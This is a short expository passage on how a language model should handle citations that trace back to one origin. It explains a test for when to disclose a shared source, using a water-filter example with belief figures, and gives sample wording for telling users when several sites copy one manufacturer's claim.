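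An answer that links to three pages looks better supported than an answer that links to one. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they don't check them. Listing three copies of a press release as three citations would therefore mislead people, even if every link worked. It would be better to cite only the press release, or whichever copy is closest to it.

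A model shouldn't always point out that its sources share an origin. If three directories list a shop's opening hours and all got them from the shop, readers don't need to know that, because the shop is the best source for its hours and has no reason to lie about them.

A reasonable test is to compare the model's belief after counting every page with its belief after counting each origin once. If the difference could change the answer or what the user does, the model should mention it. In the filter example, the beliefs are 0.82 and 0.33, so the model clearly should. Without the laboratory's report, they would be 0.96 and 0.75. Both favor the firm, but somebody buying the filter for a baby's drinking water would still want to know that only the manufacturer had tested it.

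The model should name the origin, because a customer learns very little from "sources are limited". A good answer might say, "Three sites give a figure of 99%, but all of them took it from the manufacturer. The one independent test found much less." If the model can't establish that the pages are copies, it can say that they appear to share a source.

The same applies when a claim appears on only one page, as with those Guerra and colleagues invented. Saying "only this website reports it" is enough.
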